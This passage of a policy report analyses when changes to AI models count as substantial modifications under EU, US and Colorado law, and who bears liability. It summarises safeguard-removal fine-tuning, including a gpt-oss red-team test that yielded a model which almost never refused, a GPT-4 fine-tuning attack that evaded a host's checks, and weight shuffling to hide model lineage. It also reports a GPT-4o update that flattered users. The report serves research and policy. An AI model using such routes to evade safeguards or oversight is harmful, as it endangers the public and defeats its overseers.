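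The rule is hardest to apply to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Someone might ask an agent to fill a gap in next month's staff rota, and the agent might search for applicants and rank them without being told to. No person has changed the system's purpose in any ordinary sense. The current wording doesn't make clear who would be responsible, and CERRE asks the Commission to clarify this.

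### The six changes in a high-risk system

Suppose the example firm had built its assistant to rank job applicants and had assessed it for that purpose. The table gives two versions of each change, on the assumption that the firm did not foresee any of them in its assessment.

| Change | Probably not substantial | Probably substantial |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Asking for shorter explanations, with the same rankings | Asking for rankings of current staff for promotion |
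| Document retrieval | Correcting a typing error in a job description | Adding attendance records and performance reviews |
| Steering vector | Making the explanations more polite, with the same rankings | Making the system more cautious, so that it rejects more people with career breaks |
| Bias edit | The same change in politeness | The same change in caution |
| LoRA adapter | Teaching the system a new layout for its reports | Training that widens the gap in errors between men and women |
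| Full fine-tuning | The same new layout, if tests find no other effect | The same wider gap |

Any technique can count as a substantial modification or not, depending on what the change does. A system prompt can qualify, while an edit to the stored weights may not. A steering vector and a bias edit with the same effect are therefore always classified the same way. This is also true under the compute test, but there the classification doesn't depend on their effect.

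The disadvantage, as with other behavioural tests, is that the firm learns the answer only after making the change and trying the system on a good range of applications. Full fine-tuning also needs more checking than a reworded prompt, even if both prove harmless, because it could have altered far more.

### Planning changes in advance

American regulation of medical devices offers a practical way to reduce this uncertainty. Since 2022, federal law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying for permission again. The FDA recommends that a plan for AI software describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

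Suppose a company sells software that marks possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software twice a year on images from new makes of scanner. The protocol would specify where the images come from, who labels them and which ones the company sets aside for testing. It might also require each new version to detect at least 92% of strokes overall and at least 90% in every age group.

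The company can release a new version under the plan if it detects 94% overall and at least 91% in each group, but not if it detects 95% overall and only 87% among patients over 80. A version that is also designed to detect tumours would be outside the plan however well it performed, because the plan doesn't cover a new medical use. The company would have to follow the FDA's ordinary rules for changes, which may require a new application.

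The plan replaces a vague argument about whether a change is substantial with a check against written limits. The AI Act's exception for planned changes could work similarly, but the FDA reviews the American plan before the product goes on sale, while the provider of a European hiring system normally writes and checks its own. A provider could therefore set generous limits, and an authority might not look at them until something went wrong.

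A plan also protects only against problems that its writers thought to test for, and it covers one product at a time. CERRE illustrates the second problem with a hospital that has four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications after surgery. Its rating feeds into a system that advises on anaesthetic doses during the operation and another that monitors patients for deterioration on the ward. The ward system's output then helps the hospital allocate beds.

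Suppose the vendor of the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. One elderly patient's estimated risk of death falls from 12% to 8%, below the 10% cut-off for the high-risk group. The ward system now waits for worse vital signs before it raises an alarm, because its designers tuned it to the old ratings. It may miss a deterioration it would have caught before, although nobody has modified it and the new rating is more accurate.

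Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines treat linked systems as one for classification if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This would help to establish that the hospital's arrangement is high-risk, but not whether the modification was made by the vendor that improved its product or the hospital that connected it to the other systems. At a minimum, the hospital needs advance notice of such updates so that it can retest the systems that depend on the vendor's product.

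### Dates, missing guidance and missing baselines

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendments postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for uses in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Only one of the expected standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. The European Union did not change the exception for planned learning.

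The definition still matters to providers now, because the Act generally covers high-risk systems already on the market when its rules start only if their design later changes significantly. The preamble equates such a change with substantial modification. A vendor with an old hiring system could therefore stay outside most of the rules until it makes a large enough change, which gives it an incentive to leave a mediocre system unchanged.

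In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promised to publish guidelines on substantial modification in 2026. They do not seem to have appeared by early December, even as a draft.

CERRE suggests that the guidelines describe a change as likely to affect compliance if it adds functions that create or increase risks, or if it significantly alters the system's performance or qualities such as fairness and robustness. The guidelines would list the kinds of change that can do this, including changes to the model, the surrounding software, the safeguards and human oversight. They would also give examples of changes that do and do not count, as the Union's guidance on medical software already does. CERRE wants the guidelines to be as useful to engineering and product teams as to legal departments.

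It also argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the rules, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series of papers, though CERRE states that the conclusions are the author's own. The argument is reasonable regardless, but exempting routine updates creates a risk that many small changes will add up to a large one. If each monthly update widened the gap between two groups of applicants by half a point, the gap would grow by six points in a year, although no single update would look important.

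CERRE proposes periodically reviewing whether the updates together amount to a substantial modification, and says the Commission should weigh such a review against the extra work. The review would take little work if providers kept a copy of the version they originally assessed and tested each update against it instead of the previous month's version.

The main objection to this approach is that it needs a baseline to compare the changed system with. A hiring system has a conformity assessment that describes its purpose and acceptable performance, but a general chatbot normally has no such assessment because its provider did not sell it as a high-risk system. CERRE acknowledges that the framework therefore cannot work in the same way for general-purpose systems, and it asks the Commission for guidance without proposing another baseline.

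The objection is less serious when someone gives a chatbot a clear new purpose. An authority can see that a tool for ranking CVs is a recruiting tool without an earlier assessment, and the company that built the tool can make the first one. The objection is much more serious when the purpose stays general and only the risk changes. If a firm steers a chatbot in a way that weakens its refusals, no document records how often the chatbot was supposed to refuse. The developer's published test results could serve as a rough baseline, and a careful firm could test the unmodified system before changing it.

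### Liability for a modified product

Product safety law mostly applies before anyone is hurt, while product liability law decides who pays afterwards. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. They must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

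Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. The directive uses the definition of substantial modification in the relevant safety law. If that law sets no threshold, the directive applies a test much like the Blue Guide's first two conditions. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year period within which people can usually bring claims.

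This rule makes little difference to the example firm, because it sells the assistant under its own name and so is already the product's manufacturer, whichever of the six changes it makes. The rule matters more for the firm's customers. Suppose a chain of tool shops buys the assistant, retrains it without the firm's consent to give repair advice, and supplies it to other shops. If someone follows the assistant's advice to remove the guard from a saw and is injured, the chain may be liable as a manufacturer. If the firm had authorised the retraining, the change would count as within the firm's control, and the firm could also be liable for it.

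A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. An engineer can often show that a machine's new motor did not affect its old brakes. Full fine-tuning may change every weight in a model, so there may be no unaffected part. A separate adapter or a steering vector makes the defence easier, because the modifier can switch it off and ask the model the same question again. If the original model gives the same dangerous advice, the modification probably did not cause it. Firms therefore have a reason to prefer changes they can undo and to keep a copy of the original model.

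The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an adapter as a hobby is not liable under it. A company that builds the adapter into a commercial product is liable for defects in the product, including any that came from the adapter. Software supplied at no charge can still be commercial, for example if users provide personal data in exchange and the supplier uses that data for its own business.

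American law treats modification mainly as a defence for the original manufacturer. In many states, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that someone substantially altered the product after the sale and that the alteration caused the injury. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in the safety gate supplied with it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the employer's alteration.

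The same court limited the defence in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), after a worker was hurt by a meat grinder whose guard his employer had removed. The manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of using the grinder without its guard. Some other states deny or limit the defence if the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration.

Deleting a model's refusals closely resembles cutting a hole in a safety gate. But developers know that people do this to open-weight models, so a court that gives weight to foreseeability might reject the substantial modification defence. American courts also have not settled when AI software counts as a product.

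The AI LEAD Act, a bill Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. A company that uses somebody else's system could be liable as its developer if the company substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. What counts as substantial would then determine who pays damages as well as who files paperwork.

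Colorado's 2024 AI law used a narrower test, limited to the risk of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by an AI system. As passed, it treated anyone who made an "intentional and substantial modification" to an AI system as a developer, and defined this as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of such discrimination. Like the European rule, it made an exception for changes from a system's continued learning that an initial assessment had planned for. Legislators have since reopened the law, so the definition is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to current Colorado law.

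A firm could apply that definition more easily than the European one, because it would have to test for only one kind of risk. A retailer that retrained its hiring system would compare error rates between groups of applicants and would not have to decide whether the system's purpose had changed. But the definition would miss a change that made a medical assistant more dangerous for everyone equally. The word "deliberate" also leaves some doubt about a firm that changes a system on purpose without intending, or even noticing, the new risk. The wording seems to require only that the change be deliberate and the risk foreseeable, so a firm that skipped testing could not defend itself by saying it was unaware of the risk.

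## Responsibility for changes to open-weight and hosted models

When a change counts as a modification, the law must also specify who is responsible for it. The upstream developer knows the original model but may never learn of the change, and the modifier often knows little about the original model. Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, which a government can combine: regulating modifiers directly, requiring upstream developers to prepare for modifications, and relying on tort law (the law on compensation for harm) and voluntary guidance.

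### Who could carry the duty

Under direct regulation, an authority can act against the firm that made a dangerous change. The firm might have to register, test the modified model, report incidents or replace safeguards it had weakened. If the upstream developer has written a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use, the firm might only have to show that the argument still holds after the change.

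The number of firms would make supervision difficult for a regulator. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Small firms might leave the market or ignore rules they could not afford to follow. Williams and colleagues also expect a shortage of people able to write and check safety cases, which could lower the quality of the work. A firm that fine-tunes a model through someone else's service may not have enough access to find or fix a problem.

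A 2025 British bill proposed regulating one narrow purpose directly, through an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Such a rule needs no threshold for compute or data, because it depends on the purpose of the modification.

Regulating upstream developers keeps the number of regulated companies small. The law could require these developers to test how modifications might raise a model's risk, vet the customers who want to modify it, or leave a safety margin for the changes they expect. Many large developers already do some of this. Hacker and Holweg add the economic argument that the law should place a burden on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. If one developer fixes a fault at the source, a thousand firms do not each have to fix it. The argument works well for faults already in the original model, but less well for faults that a modifier introduces,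 since the modifier can often avoid those most cheaply by choosing better data.

Duties on the original developer also leave gaps. The regulator may have no power over a modifier who ignores the developer's terms. A developer could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the developer is forbidden to use. Strict duties would give developers a reason to ban modifications or to keep long records of what their customers do. Once anyone can download the weights, vetting and monitoring are mostly impractical.

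An advantage of tort law is that legislators need not predict every harm. But an injured person usually has to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, while the companies hold most of the evidence. Courts also develop the law slowly and act only after the harm, which makes tort law a weak protection against catastrophes. Contracts can also change who bears the losses, since a developer's terms can require the modifier to cover the developer's losses, or the developer to cover the modifier's.

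### Which modifiers to cover

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both upstream developers and those who modify their models. They say a country that regulates upstream developers should require those developers to consider how others might modify their models. It should regulate modifiers too only if some could still raise risk to an unacceptable level despite these measures.

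A good criterion for choosing those modifiers would track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to evade and exempt most firms. Williams and colleagues assess 15 candidate criteria and list drawbacks for each. The table shows some of them.

| Basis for covering a modifier | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the company | Easy to check, and large firms can afford the duties | Poor guide to risk |
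| Control over the weights | Easy to check, and the firm may be able to fix problems | May seem to penalise open-weight models |
| Compute or amount of data used | Relatively easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards, and a firm can stop just below the limit |
| Training on data about weapons of mass destruction | Targets some of the gravest risks | Hard to separate from ordinary biology or chemistry |
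| Gain in capability | Tracks some risks well | The firm learns the result only after making the change |

They therefore combine several criteria. Their scheme would exempt anyone who modifies a model that regulation does not already cover. It would cover a firm that had intentionally or knowingly made a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards. It would also cover a firm that had other reasons to believe its change had created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the upstream developer, a large gain in the model's capability in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute.

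For compute, they suggest an initial limit of perhaps 10% of the amount that brings an original model under regulation. The American threshold is 10²⁶ operations, so the limit would be 10²⁵. The customer-service firm's full fine-tuning of the larger example model takes 3 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/33,000 of that limit.

A covered modifier would have to register and describe its change, then show either that the change had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that the modifier had dealt with the increase, for example by using the model only in a restricted setting.

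This scheme treats a steering vector and an edited bias term alike, because it depends on how a change affects the safeguards. It would also exclude nearly all ordinary fine-tuning. Its weakness is the word "knowingly", which gives firms a reason not to test. Suppose the customer-service firm steers its model towards caution and accidentally makes its refusals easier to bypass. If the firm discovers this in testing and releases the model anyway, it has knowingly altered a safeguard. If it never tests, it can say that it did not know. Requiring a standard set of refusal tests before release would remove this incentive, at little cost to the firm.

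Williams and colleagues mention a possible exemption that would matter greatly for open-weight models. A modifier might have no duties if the upstream developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. The developer would first have to try removing those safeguards.

### The dispute over published weights

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required the original developer to assess the risks of derivative models. Critics argued that a developer cannot foresee or control what other people do with published weights. If so, a cautious developer could comply only by not publishing them. Supporters replied that developers can foresee cheap modification, and that only the developer can prepare for it because nobody can recall the weights after publication.

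Both sides have a point, because a developer can foresee some modifications and not others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Any developer who publishes a capable model can expect this to happen to it. But the developer cannot foresee that one insurer will train the model on old claims records and end up with a chatbot that treats some applicants unfairly.

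The European Commission agrees with the critics about changes above its one-third compute threshold: it does not expect upstream developers to foresee how these changes affect systemic risk. This is plausible when another company trains the model on trillions of new tokens, but much less so when a change costs a few hundred dollars, because the developer can make the same change and test the result.

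American product law has long drawn a similar distinction. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio case, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, where the court said that a manufacturer is not responsible for every misuse of its product, but that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect. It is unclear whether a court would apply this to model weights. That would depend partly on whether a better design existed, and one may not exist for open-weight models.

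The critics' argument about control is stronger. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own computers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published later that year, because the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

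It would therefore be unreasonable to require developers to control weights they have already published, but reasonable to require them to investigate a model before publishing its weights. At least one open-weight developer, the Chinese company Z.AI, accepts this. It helped to write the framework set out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which calls for developers to fine-tune a model before release to test the worst case. The framework also calls for lower limits on dangerous capabilities than a closed model would need, because the developer cannot add controls after release.

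They also list what a country would lose if developers stopped publishing weights. Hospitals and other organisations could not run the same models on their own premises to protect sensitive data, researchers could not study their internal workings, and speakers of less common languages would depend on companies with little interest in serving them. These losses are a good reason to apply pre-release duties only to the most capable models, as Tse and colleagues do.

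### Testing the worst case before release

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b for malicious modification before publishing it in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a developer should test for a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. This is close to what supporters of SB 1047 wanted developers to do.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a model like it from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they produced a version that almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

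On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. The modified model remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically for that.

The team compared the modified model with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than an open-weight model from DeepSeek that could search the web. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

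Training for cybersecurity achieved little. The team trained the model on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. The modified model did slightly better on a separate set of professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated attacks on a computer network without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early.

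OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the modified versions were below the High level, and the company published the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was small and left out some skills, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try restoring the biology data OpenAI had removed from the original training. A determined attacker might have done better. The results are also specific to models from 2025 and provide little evidence about the more capable ones that have followed.

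Regulators who use such tests should also account for risk that builds up over successive releases. OpenAI gave weight to marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models. Suppose ten developers in succession each publish a model that scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have raised the best available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

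Still, the experiment weakens the claim that developers cannot foresee worst-case modification. OpenAI estimated it in advance, at least for two kinds of harm, and used the estimate in its decision. Developers covered by SB 1047 could also have afforded a $1 million test, since the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

At $2 per processor-hour, the assumed budget of $1 million buys about 9 × 10²³ operations. For the example model with 70 billion parameters, that is less than half of the 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations at which European rules treat a modifier as a provider. An attacker could spend the whole budget on making the model more dangerous and still count as a user.

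Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. A year later, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Other developers may have run tests privately, but regulators and customers cannot rely on unpublished results.

### Safeguards that survive further training

If a test shows that a modified model would be dangerous, the developer can withhold the weights. It can also try to make the safeguards harder to remove, which researchers call improving tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues say that a modifier with enough data and training can undo the safeguards of any model, so a realistic aim is to increase how much of each is needed.

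A claim of tamper resistance therefore means little unless it states how much training the safeguard withstood. At the prices used above, removing a safeguard that failed after 10¹⁸ operations would cost about $1 in computing. Removing one that held until 10²³ would cost about $110,000, which would stop most individuals but not a government or a large criminal group. Even a high cost offers limited protection once someone has paid it because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a single person can share a modified model with everyone else.

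The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data, so that anyone modifying the model has to teach it the subject, not just stop it from refusing. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which this greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In one, the filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic. It has little effect on tendencies such as refusing harmful requests, and nobody knows whether it can remove hacking skills without also removing the skills that defenders need.

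Filtering training data has not always worked for biology either. OpenAI removed hazardous biology documents from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two performed about equally well in biology, so halving the data had evidently made little difference.

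*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) gives a similar warning for specialised models. It reports on Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers left some dangerous data out of its training set. Fine-tuning could still recover harmful capabilities. Even without fine-tuning, the model's activations contained enough information to predict a virus's virulence about as well as a model trained without the filtering.

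Other researchers change the training method so that later fine-tuning has less effect on the safeguards. Their results are hard to compare because each team has tended to choose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of tampering. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that deleting information from a model does not prove that the model will resist tampering. Tse and colleagues also conclude that current safeguards typically fail when someone tampers with them.

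A law that required tamper-proof safeguards would effectively ban publishing the weights of capable models. A more sensible law could require developers to report how much further training their safeguards withstood, and in which tests.

Safeguards that were even modestly resistant to fine-tuning would help honest modifiers. The customer-service firm's adapter takes at most 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, which costs less than $50. If the original safeguards could survive 10²⁰ operations of ordinary fine-tuning, the firm would probably not damage them by accident. The same safeguards would only briefly delay someone trying to remove them.

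### Hosted models

A host that runs a model for its customers has much more control than a developer who publishes weights. It can inspect training data, test the result and cut off a customer. Williams and colleagues compare such measures with the European rules on chemicals that people can use to make explosives, under which sellers must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, as a host can also do.

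A host's control is incomplete. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions without triggering the checks on the training data or on the model's inputs and outputs. A host also has to balance security against privacy, since a customer may not want the host to read confidential records.

In Europe, the first question is who made the change. The Commission's guidelines address this only in a footnote, which suggests looking at who controls the weights. The footnote does not apply this idea to particular services, so the cases below are open to argument.

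Suppose the customer-service firm uploads its 100 million tokens to the upstream developer's service. The developer trains an adapter and keeps it on its own computers, where the firm can use it but not download it. Control over the weights suggests that the developer is the modifier. Under the guidelines, the training then looks like further work by the original provider on its own model, and such work never creates a new model. The developer would have to update its documentation to cover a change whose purpose it may not know. The case for calling the firm the modifier would be stronger if the firm could download the adapter and run it elsewhere.

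The footnote is less helpful when a cloud company hosts somebody else's open-weight model, because it distinguishes the original provider from a downstream actor, and here the cloud company and its customer are both downstream. By the same reasoning, the cloud company would be the modifier if it kept the adapter to itself. That could discourage it from offering very large fine-tuning jobs, though an ordinary adapter would be far below the one-third threshold.

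The party that controls the weights can usually withdraw a dangerous model, but it isn't necessarily the party that made the model dangerous. In this example the firm chose the data and the purpose, so it would be fairer to hold it responsible for those choices and the host responsible for making reasonable checks and acting on complaints. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar conclusion about tort law, under which each party should do what is reasonable given its control over the system.

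**Steering controls.** A host might offer a slider that makes answers more cautious or more frank by changing the strength of a steering vector. This does not change the weights, so the Commission's factor does not apply directly. The host should be responsible for every setting it allows, because it chose the vector and wrote the software, and the customer only picks a number. The vendor of a hiring system should likewise be responsible for the settings it offers. If customers can upload their own vectors, the service is more like hosted fine-tuning, because the host has not chosen the change and may not have tested it.

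Some chatbots remember facts about a user by saving notes and adding them to later prompts. Hacker and Holweg normally treat customised chatbots with memory modules as insubstantial modifications, unless someone has designed the memory or the instructions to produce harmful or misleading answers. A host could instead store what it learns about a user in a small personal adapter that it keeps retraining. The weights in use would then change, and the user would have supplied the training data without deciding to train anything. Only the host could sensibly be responsible for this modification, because no one else would know about it.

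Hacker and Holweg argue that a company should also count as the provider of someone else's general-purpose model if it puts its own name on the model, as in their hypothetical "PromptCompany-GPT", even if it has changed nothing. They borrow this from the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems. The idea protects people who trust the brand, but Hacker and Holweg also say that a company could avoid the provider's duties by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". Because the rule would be so easy to avoid, it would not protect people for long.

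Hosts may also have to act once they learn of a problem. In 2013 Germany's highest civil court held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box because it had a duty to prevent them once it was notified. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same principle to language models, including modified ones. A host can meet such a duty by blocking an answer or unloading an adapter, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only warn people.

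### Testing the original and modified models together

Responsibility is easier to divide if someone can show which change caused a fault. Hacker and Holweg propose a form of joint testing called federated compliance. The upstream developer tests the original model, the modifier repeats the tests on its version, and the two compare results. The modifier also tests its version in the setting where people will use it.

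Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot to assess car insurance applications. Testers give 1,000 applications to both the original model and the fine-tuned one, and count the answers that treat someone unfairly because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. If the original model gives 2 such answers and the fine-tuned one gives 60, the fine-tuning probably caused the problem. If the counts are 58 and 60, the original model already had the problem, and the difference of two could easily be chance. If they are 20 and 60, the original developer and the company that fine-tuned the model have both contributed, and Hacker and Holweg would make both liable to the injured person.

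The comparison requires an exact copy of the original model. For an open-weight model, this is easy to provide if the modifier has kept the file. For a hosted model, the developer may have replaced the original by the time anyone complains. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference versions. Storage is not an obstacle, since the example model takes up only 140 gigabytes.

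The scheme would encourage developers to deposit their models by shifting the burden of proof. If a developer had not deposited its model, a court would presume that the original was at fault until the developer showed otherwise, which it could do by letting a neutral third party test the model in confidence. This would need new legislation, and the pressure to deposit would mean the scheme was not fully voluntary.

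A second voluntary register would record the main features of modified models. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for the few modifiers they would regulate, and compare it with European food law, which requires a business to be able to name its supplier and its customers. For the customer-service firm, an entry might list the original model and its version, the addition of a LoRA adapter trained on manuals and correspondence, and the results of refusal tests, and would take little time to write. People who modify models for criminal purposes would not register, so the register would mainly help with accidents and with faults that spread from one widely used model to many others.

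Joint testing has a more basic problem with open-weight models. On the biological questions, the original gpt-oss scored zero and the version without refusals scored above the expert baseline. Comparing the scores alone would attribute the whole difference to the modifier, although most of the knowledge probably came from the original training. That may be right in a lawsuit against someone who deliberately removed the safeguards. It would be wrong for a regulator deciding whether the developer should have published the weights, because the regulator needs to know what the original model can do without refusals.

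### How little harm anyone has traced

Williams and colleagues found that verifiable cases of harm from a downstream modification were "surprisingly scarce". They think this may be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm, and because journalists usually report the misuse of an AI system without asking whether someone had modified its model. They suspect that modified image models produced at least some of the fake pornographic pictures and political videos in the news, but could not confirm it.

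The evidence linking models to harm is stronger for whole classes of models than for individual ones. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Modification clearly contributes to this serious harm, but the finding does not show which modified model produced a given picture or who made that model.

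There is less evidence of harm from modified text models. Researchers have found versions fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but their existence doesn't show that they hurt anyone. The available evidence doesn't settle whether the lack of traced cases means that modified text models have done little harm so far, or that nobody is in a position to notice the harm because developers can't track open-weight models after publishing them.

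This uncertainty is a problem for the plan to regulate modifiers only if enough harm comes to light. If investigators cannot tell which model was involved or where it came from, the count of known harms will stay low however many occur. A government that wants to wait for evidence would have to start collecting it now, by asking investigators of serious incidents to record the model, its version and any known changes.

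## Tracing whether one model derives from another

Investigators have to identify the model involved in an incident before they can record which one it was. An authority that applies a rule on modified models also needs to identify the earlier model to use for comparison. If the modifier doesn't name the original, the authority has to work it out from the model's files or answers.

### Hashes and signatures

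A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and no one knows a feasible way to construct two different files that share one. An auditor can therefore compute the hash of the 140-gigabyte file that the example firm runs and compare it with the hash the upstream developer published. If they match, the firm has the original weights.

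A hash mismatch reveals much less than a match. Changing one weight out of 70 billion produces a completely different hash, and so does training a new model from scratch. Saving the same numbers in another format also changes the hash of every weights file, as does quantisation, even if the quantised model behaves almost as before.

Steering causes the opposite error, because it changes the model's behaviour without changing the hash of its weights. The steered model that Cao and colleagues found more harmful than its fine-tuned counterpart would have passed a hash check.

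A developer can digitally sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show where the signer got the weights, so a firm could download someone else's model, fine-tune it, rename it and sign the result.

Signatures would be more useful if they covered everything that shapes the model's answers. The example firm could sign a list of the hashes of its weights, adapter, steering vector, system prompt and software. Adding a steering vector would then change the signed list. A customer who uses the model over the internet would still have to trust that the firm's server had loaded the files on the list.

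### Labels and bills of materials

On Hugging Face, whoever uploads a model can name its parent and label the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge of several models or a quantised version. The site uses these labels to draw a family tree.

The labels record relationships that a hash cannot, but they depend on what the uploader knows and chooses to disclose. If a company fine-tunes a model without naming the parent, the tree can't be traced back past that company's model. Steering vectors also have no label of their own, and a model with a merged adapter counts as a fine-tune, because "merge" refers to a combination of models.

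The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March. If that count relies on the labels, it omits undeclared derivatives and counts a quantised copy the same as a model that had months of further training.

An AI bill of materials lists what an AI product contains, such as its models, their versions and licences, and the data used to adapt them. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats that software companies already use for ordinary components, have fields for AI models. CycloneDX can also list a component's ancestors. If researchers find a flaw in a base model, a buyer with these lists can quickly search for the affected products.

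The inventory's accuracy depends on the information suppliers provide. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group for small software companies, told the American government that contractors cannot audit how a third party trained an open-weight model. A contractor could therefore name its base model correctly but know very little about what went into it.

### Comparing two sets of weights

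Someone who has both models' weights can test whether one derives from the other without relying on declarations. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed tests of whether two models started from separate random weights. A developer normally sets a new model's weights to random numbers before training it, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them.

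One of their tests uses the order of a layer's hidden units, the numbers the layer computes on the way to its output. The order is arbitrary, because an engineer could swap the first and second units, make the matching swap in the next set of weights, and get the same answers. Similar units would therefore be in the same positions only by chance in two models trained from separate random starts, while a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's order.

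The software pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the same order. For two independent models with ten units each, the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or about 1 in 3.6 million. Real layers have thousands of units, so a perfect match by chance is far less likely. The test returns a p-value, the probability that independent models would match at least this well.

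Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, which form 210 pairs. They identified all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's own training, or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. A single outside firm that did this much further training would cross the European Union's one-third threshold. So a model's descent can be obvious from its weights even when the law treats it as a new model.

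Someone who wants to hide that one model derives from another can shuffle the hidden units after fine-tuning, which defeats this test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that matches corresponding units before comparing them. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results behaved like one on 141 independent pairs and were close to zero for every related pair they tried. The test still worked when they retrained whole layers from scratch, and it works across different architectures. It also identified which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had used to build a smaller one.

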